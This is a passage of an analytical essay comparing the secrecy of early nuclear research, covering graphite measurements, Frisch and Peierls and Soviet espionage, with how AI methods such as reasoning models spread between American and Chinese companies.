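Szilard's paper contained little that was new in principle to the Germans. Werner Heisenberg had given the army a theory of the reactor two months before Szilard finished. But the Germans lacked a good layout. In July 1939 Szilard had realised that separate lumps of uranium, spaced through the moderator, would work better than a uniform mixture or layers. According to Ord, German physicists mostly used layers and first tried lumps in February 1945. Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures, which need uranium enriched in uranium-235.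 When spies reported in 1943 that natural uranium would work, the Soviet physicists found the better layout almost at once. Physicists in several countries had rediscovered the principle of the reactor within months, but the better layout took some of them years.

Turner's idea stayed secret for a much shorter time. On 17 July 1940, about seven weeks after Turner wrote to Szilard, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close collaborator of Heisenberg, completed a report on obtaining energy from uranium-238. Its title, *Die Möglichkeit der Energiegewinnung aus 238 U*, nearly matches Turner's "Atomic Energy from U238". Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) write in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that Weizsäcker had thought of using element 93, which decays too quickly, and that he corrected this after reading McMillan and Abelson's letter. So the Germans had most of Turner's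 idea themselves and got the rest from an American journal. But they could do little with it, because they had neither a reactor nor a suitable cyclotron to make even a trace of plutonium.

Perhaps the most effective secret of 1940 was Frisch and Peierls's estimate that a bomb would need a few kilograms of uranium-235, which they sent to the British government instead of a journal. The only published estimate, by Joliot's associate Francis Perrin, was tens of tons of uranium. Popp and colleagues believe that German physicists were perfectly able to repeat the work, which had taken Frisch and Peierls a few days, but they find no sign that anyone did. The Americans also missed the essential point until they learned it from the British. The same secret held against the Soviet Union for almost three years, until spies broke it.

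### Graphite and the German project

Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The strong form of the claim is that secrecy about graphite doomed the German project.

The case for it begins in Heidelberg in January 1941, when Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen packed graphite bricks from the firm Siemens into a sphere and measured how far neutrons spread through it. The farther they spread, the less the graphite absorbs. Physicists express the chance of absorption as a cross-section, the effective target area that each nucleus presents to a neutron. Bothe and Jensen calculated it from

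σₐ = 1 ÷ (3 × N² × σₛ × L²)

where σₐ is the absorption cross-section, N is the number of atoms per unit of volume, σₛ is the cross-section for scattering (deflecting a neutron without absorbing it) and L is the distance measured, 36 centimetres. The answer was 9.2 millibarns, a millibarn being 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres. To find out how much of this came from impurities, they burned some graphite and tested the ash, which accounted for 1.7 millibarns. That left about 7.5 for carbon itself. A colleague had calculated that neutrons could not multiply in a graphite reactor if the figure exceeded 7.8, and Bothe concluded that graphite was hardly usable.

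Anderson and Fermi had obtained 3.0 nine months earlier. If Bothe had known this, he would have had good reason to suspect an impurity that the ash did not contain. The Americans told the British about a similar mistake, but nobody could tell the Germans about theirs. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, in which a heavier isotope replaces ordinary hydrogen. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged the world's main heavy-water plant, in occupied Norway. After the war Heisenberg blamed Bothe, saying that air between the bricks had absorbed neutrons.

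Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, re-examined the wartime reports and simulated Bothe's experiment. They found that even 1 per cent of air would have raised the result to 17.7 millibarns, so Heisenberg's explanation fails. Bothe's main error was to use a scattering figure about a fifth too low, as Fermi did. Because that figure is in the denominator, the error made absorption look too high. The corrected value for the Siemens graphite is still 7.7 millibarns, since the material contained a good deal of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Its impurities were equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, against 3.4 in the worst graphite Fermi tested and 1.4 in the best.

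German physicists discovered the boron without Fermi's help. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen reported that the Siemens graphite contained it. Bothe had missed it because much of the boron escapes when graphite burns, and he apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. The army distributed reports only to those it thought needed them, so German secrecy may also have contributed to the confusion. The army's reviewers knew about the impurities by February 1942, but they judged it "practically impossible to produce carbon with a higher degree of purity".

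Events in the United States suggest that Fermi's number would not have solved the German problem. Fermi burned some graphite about two weeks before Bothe did and was also puzzled to find less than half the expected boron in the ash. In February 1941, ten months after the secret measurement, Szilard still wrote that heavy water and beryllium looked more promising. According to Park and colleagues, the figure of 3.0 was partly luck, because errors in the method hid the effect of impurities, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

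Graphite became practical only after physicists learned, in the winter of 1941–42, of an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. The government then took over the largest manufacturer's production capacity, and the reactor that Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942 contained about 350 tonnes of graphite. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, before Fermi made his measurement, and was short of coke even for steel. A Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, which might have been enough for a better measurement but not for a reactor.

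Even with a working reactor, Germany would still have been a long way from a bomb. In December 1941, with the war in the east going badly, the army decided to concentrate on projects that would yield results within about nine months, and it soon gave up control of the uranium work. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, heard the physicists' case and concluded that no bomb would be ready during the war. Popp and de Klerk estimate that the project employed fewer than a hundred people and cost about a thousandth as much as the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

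Historians disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. According to Popp and colleagues, the historian Mark Walker holds that the scientists did what they could with the materials available, but that a new weapon had little priority while Germany was winning, and that the army needed quicker results once it was not. Popp and colleagues reply that the scientists never worked out how a bomb would function, and that no bomb programme failed, because none ever began. *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb* (Reed, 2025), a review of Walker's latest book, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes of failure. On any of these accounts, Germany would have had no bomb even if Fermi had published his figure. Withholding it may have had the smaller effect of denying German physicists a reason to look at graphite again.

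### Unread papers and missing names

The Germans might also have found an encouraging result about graphite in print. According to Ord, Soviet physicists correctly worked out how good a moderator it was and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but the countries that would have gained most seem not to have noticed. A paper by Fermi would have attracted more attention, but publication alone did not guarantee that a result reached the people who needed it.

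Ord says the neptunium letter went unnoticed too. He is right about the Soviet Union, where physicists did not use it until 1943, after spies had alerted them to plutonium, but he is probably wrong about Germany, if Popp and colleagues are right about Weizsäcker.

Secrecy could also attract attention. Ord writes that in 1940 Soviet physicists realised that the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals. They could not infer from this how to build one, and the realisation did not immediately lead to a large Soviet effort. The Soviet programme lost priority when Germany invaded in 1941, and in 1943 it had only about 20 scientists.

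A similar slip followed in 1945, when the first release of the Smyth Report included a sentence the Americans had meant to leave out, about a technical problem with reactors. They removed it from the second release, but Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and the deletion alerted them to the problem's importance.

### "No secret to be kept"

After Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had built the bomb argued that secrecy could not preserve the American monopoly. Some of them founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. The blog post *Scientific secrets?* quotes their claim that there was "no secret to be kept". They argued that Soviet scientists were equally able to discover facts about nature, so secrecy could at best slow them slightly, and it would also hold back American science. Nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked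 on radar rather than the bomb, set out to deduce the bomb's technical details from unclassified material.

This was close to what C. P. Snow had said in 1939, but scientists now added that other countries might have the knowledge and resources to make a bomb within as little as five years, according to *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021). President Truman told his secretary of state in September 1945 that there was no "precious secret" to steal. Churchill thought the practical methods of production were worth protecting, though nobody could hand those over as a set of formulas. Congress nevertheless placed tight controls on information through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

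The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. The forecast was slightly too long, but Soviet physicists had thousands of pages from spies, and their first bomb was a copy of an American one. The scientists had assumed that Soviet physicists would work things out for themselves.

Estimates of how much time this saved vary. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian David Holloway, who thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts the intelligence saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked it so laboriously. He grants that it spared them much uncertainty. Ord gives a common estimate of one to two years. These are informed guesses, but if Holloway is right, secrecy without leaks would have delayed the Soviet bomb by two or three years,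 more than the slight effect the atomic scientists allowed for.

The rest of the four-year gap does not measure how well secrecy worked. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that a bomb was possible, and the Smyth Report described much of the American route to it, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build the plants. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, estimated that uranium captured in Germany allowed the first Soviet plutonium reactor to start about a year earlier.

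## The argument applied to AI

Many people who write about AI repeat C. P. Snow's claim that secrecy is hopeless, but few set out the reasoning in full. Put together from several writers, it goes like this:

1. AI companies build on the same published research, so several of them are usually within reach of the next important idea.
2. When one company succeeds in public, its rivals learn that the idea works and roughly where to look for it.
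3. No company can rely on its rivals to hold back, so if it holds back itself, it loses customers and stops nobody.
4. Key ideas in AI therefore spread quickly, whatever any one laboratory does.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, came close to this position in 2023, after reading Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb. He had not known how many scientists in different countries saw that a bomb was possible once they heard about fission, and he concluded that the bomb "truly was inevitable". He thinks the cost of any new advance falls exponentially with time, so that what was once impossible gradually becomes unavoidable, and he expects AI to follow the same pattern. A pause would then make little difference in the long run, and several companies or countries might reach the same point together. Barak still sees some value in secrecy. He says that keeping general ideas secret failed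 to prevent the arms race, but that details such as the implosion mechanism were very useful to the Soviet Union.

Others are blunter. In an online discussion of OpenAI's reasoning models in early 2025, one participant wrote that "the secrets cannot be kept", but added that rivals would still have to do the expensive training. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, wrote that "the cat is out of the bag" for governments that want a monopoly on AI. That claim is narrower, since companies can keep their methods secret even if no government has a monopoly.

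The most recent version of the argument is in *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), for which Roberto Tallarita went through Rhodes's book to find out why people build things they consider extremely dangerous. He quotes James Chadwick, who recalled realising in 1941 that a bomb was inevitable because "everybody would think about" the ideas behind it "before long". Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is feasible, someone will almost certainly build it. But several of his reasons, such as fear of an enemy and the prestige of owning the weapon, would hold even if ideas spread slowly. Chadwick was also at least partly wrong, because as far as historians can tell, nobody in Germany repeated Frisch and Peierls's estimate of how little uranium-235 a bomb needed.

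### The opposite lesson from the same book

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, also drew on Rhodes, but in *Situational Awareness* (2024) he argued that physicists had imposed secrecy "just in time" and that AI companies should do the same. He worried that spies might steal a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the finished model) or algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods that make models cheaper to train or more capable). He thought the methods mattered more in the short run because companies were already inventing the ones they would use for years.

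He also thought companies could protect them. Perhaps only a few dozen people at a company need to know the details of a given breakthrough, so the company could vet and monitor them closely. His best evidence is from finance. People at trading firms told him that they could ruin their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet such firms keep their secrets.

His historical evidence is weaker. He says that Fermi's silence about graphite sent the German project down a wrong path that "ultimately doomed" it. But German physicists found the boron in their graphite themselves, and they had no supply of purer material for a reactor. Frisch and Peierls's estimate would have been a better example, because it stayed secret for much longer.

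Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. He also expected the companies to be years ahead if they could protect their secrets.

No American lead of several years has appeared. In April 2026 Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had not changed much on its index of capabilities, although the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI said it might be widening. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese AI was close behind the frontier, and that the United States might still secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In June Nickel and Miller (2026) wrote in *'It's a hurricane warning'* that the United States had at most six to 12 months before China could compete with the newest models. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released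 Kimi K3, which ranked third on a leading index, behind two American systems, according to Cain (2026) in *China has subverted the AI race*. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) counts three Chinese models in two months that were nearly as powerful as the American ones. American companies have since released stronger models, and none of these comparisons covers the models they keep for internal use.

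It is harder to tell whether the leaks happened. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. There is good reason to think it could. In July 2026 a security startup, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts, as Harjas (2026) recounts in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. But Anthropic attributes China's position to evasion of export controls on chips and to Chinese companies' use of American models' outputs, neither of which requires stealing a method. Aschenbrenner would expect a small gap if the secrets had leaked, but one would also expect a small gap if Chinese companies had worked out the methods themselves.

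### How the reasoning model spread

The best-documented case is the reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. The training is largely reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. Reuters reported on OpenAI's work on this, under the name Q*, in November 2023. OpenAI released a preview of the first such model, o1, in September 2024.

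In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI announced that it had trained a model with large-scale reinforcement learning. It showed that the model's accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think before answering. It published a few full examples of the model's reasoning, but hid the raw reasoning from users and did not explain the training method.

Rivals followed within months. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba previewed reasoning models in November, and Google released one in December. On 20 January 2025, four months after the o1 preview, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek let anyone download the model and published a paper on how it was trained. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, compared with perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though the o1 figure is a guess.

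Those four months measure how long it took to copy a product already on sale. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has reported hearing from an unnamed source he considers credible that OpenAI had the improvements used in o1 for some time before the release, and that other leading companies were substantially behind. If so, OpenAI kept the secret through months of press reports and rumours, and rivals caught up only after they could use the model.

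Readers asked what rivals had learned from the release that they had not learned from the rumours, and the discussion gave two answers. One was that people learned a good deal by using the model. The other was that rivals had not tried very hard before the release because they were unsure how important the idea was. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. Both stories are hearsay, but they are consistent. If a company needed only two weeks once it knew the idea worked, it had mainly lacked a reason to try. The Columbia physicists were in a similar position in January 1939, when they thought of Frisch's test within days of hearing that uranium splits.

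This also counts against part of Aschenbrenner's remedy. Reinforcement learning was among the methods he most wanted to protect, and it did reach China within the 12 to 24 months he predicted. But vetting staff and guarding buildings would not have stopped DeepSeek from learning that o1 worked, because OpenAI was selling the model.

### Why copying is not enough

A similar thing happened in biology with AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. After DeepMind showed its results at a competition in late 2020, a small academic team knew the program's general design but not its detailed architecture or training methods. Epoch AI says the team came close to reproducing the program within seven months. The team's version, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3 per cent on one of the competition's measures, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2.

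Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that copying can make up for the roughly tenfold shortage of computing power that many Chinese companies face. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the rival kept improving its own. It would also need experiments to find out which details matter, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. Copying helps the leaders too, since they read smaller companies' published work and hire their researchers.

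A rough calculation shows how methods and computing power combine. A leader's overall advantage is

(ratio of computing power) × (ratio of efficiency)

where efficiency means how much capability a company gets from each unit of computing power. Aschenbrenner assumed that better methods raise efficiency by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. The table applies his rate to a leader with ten times the computing power. Its last row uses distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI thinks this can improve efficiency several-fold, and the table assumes threefold.

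| Follower's position | Calculation | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Has all the leader's methods | 10 × 1 | 10 times |
| One year behind in methods | 10 × 3.2 | 32 times |
| Two years behind in methods | 10 × 10 | 100 times |
| Has all the leader's methods and uses distillation | 10 ÷ 3 | about 3 times |

A follower who learns every secret is still ten times worse off, so the free spread of ideas would not by itself make competitors equal. But secrecy can multiply the leader's advantage. At Aschenbrenner's rate, an advantage of about three times equals roughly a year of progress, which is near the upper end of the June estimate of China's lag. The match may be a coincidence, because the inputs are rough and some methods work better at larger scale. Epoch AI allows that a breakthrough as big as the reasoning model might let a company with less computing power catch up.

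In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner judged that better methods probably matter about as much to AI progress as growth in computing power. If he is right, a rival who gets hold of the methods gets a large share of what drives progress, and methods are far easier to take than a data centre. But finding new methods also takes computing power. Epoch AI points out that companies often need a lot of it for experiments, such as testing whether an idea still works at larger scale. The companies with the most computing power can run the most experiments, so they are likely to find replacements for any secrets they lose.

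### Two refutations in one day

Secrecy can fail before anything is public only if rivals rediscover ideas independently. A result in theoretical computer science in October 2026 looks like a striking example. In the problem called 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether *n* switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method of solving 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps, for some constant *c* greater than zero. OpenAI's AI found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, which refutes the hypothesis.

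Anthropic's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) dates OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements to 26 October. The Russian journalist Natalia Samoilova reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Models Simultaneously Refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026) that the companies reached the result independently. The shared date fits her account, since Anthropic would have had only hours to copy OpenAI's proof after it came out.

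News of OpenAI's result could have spread before publication. Xu (2026), in *OpenAI Uses AI to Refute a Foundational Hypothesis*, reports that OpenAI gave its proof to outside experts beforehand and did not ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. Nothing suggests that the experts passed it on. The two discoveries were probably independent of each other, but they had common causes. Both companies were using powerful models trained on much the same literature, and a run of earlier results had shown that AI could solve famous problems.

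In another case from 2026, Seyoon Ragavan, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a pair of professors in California submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours and 18 minutes apart. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, Ragavan and one of the professors had heard the question at the same institute that month, and both teams put it to the same OpenAI model. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier. When many researchers can use the same AI model to make discoveries, near-simultaneous discovery should become common, which strengthens the claim that several groups are usually close to the next discovery.

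These examples are weaker evidence about the methods AI companies keep secret. In mathematics, everyone knows what the open problem is, and a proof is easy to check. A company looking for a better way to train models may not know what to look for, and it needs expensive experiments to tell whether an idea works. If the leading companies use their best models only internally, their rivals also cannot use those models to make the same discoveries. Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap between them in the next few years.

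Follow-up work came as quickly after publication as it had in 1939. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof by 28 October, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

### How far the likeness goes

Fission was a single physical fact, and a physicist with ordinary equipment could confirm it in an evening. A leading AI model depends on a lot of know-how about data, training and hardware, much of which works only in combination. AI is more like the later nuclear work, when physicists in several countries understood the principle of a reactor but took years to find a good layout or pure enough graphite. The broad idea of the reasoning model spread as the discovery of fission did. The remaining secrets are more like the reactor layout, and rivals could take longer to find them.

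In 1939 physicists published almost everything, and Szilard had to ask them to stop. The leading AI companies have already stopped publishing most of their advances, as he wanted physicists to do. But like Szilard, they can't count on every other group to do the same. After DeepSeek published its recipe for a reasoning model, OpenAI's secrecy protected much less, just as Columbia's had after the first French paper.

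AI researchers also change employers more freely than the physicists who joined the wartime bomb project did. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had written to almost everyone named on the paper for Google's Gemini model to offer them senior posts. Such hiring threatens the secrecy of detailed know-how more than publication does, because an experienced researcher also remembers what failed. But researchers also move to the leading companies, and Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay.

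The largest difference is that AI companies sell what they make. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful, general-purpose tool. The Soviet Union learned from Hiroshima that a bomb worked, but nobody could buy access to the bomb and study it. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing something close to that with its model Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI estimates might amount to 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training material. A company could prevent this by limiting its best models to internal use or selected customers, but it would lose income that pays for its research.

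Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and writers draw very different advice from the same history. The Common Dreams opinion article *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) treats the Manhattan Project as proof that scientists have considerable influence over what they build. *Are you really in a race?*, which also relies on Rhodes, warns experts to make sure they have a competitor before they start racing. Greenblatt's account of o1 suggests this is good advice. His source said that OpenAI's employees believed other companies had already worked out something similar, and that the release therefore helped those companies much more than OpenAI expected.
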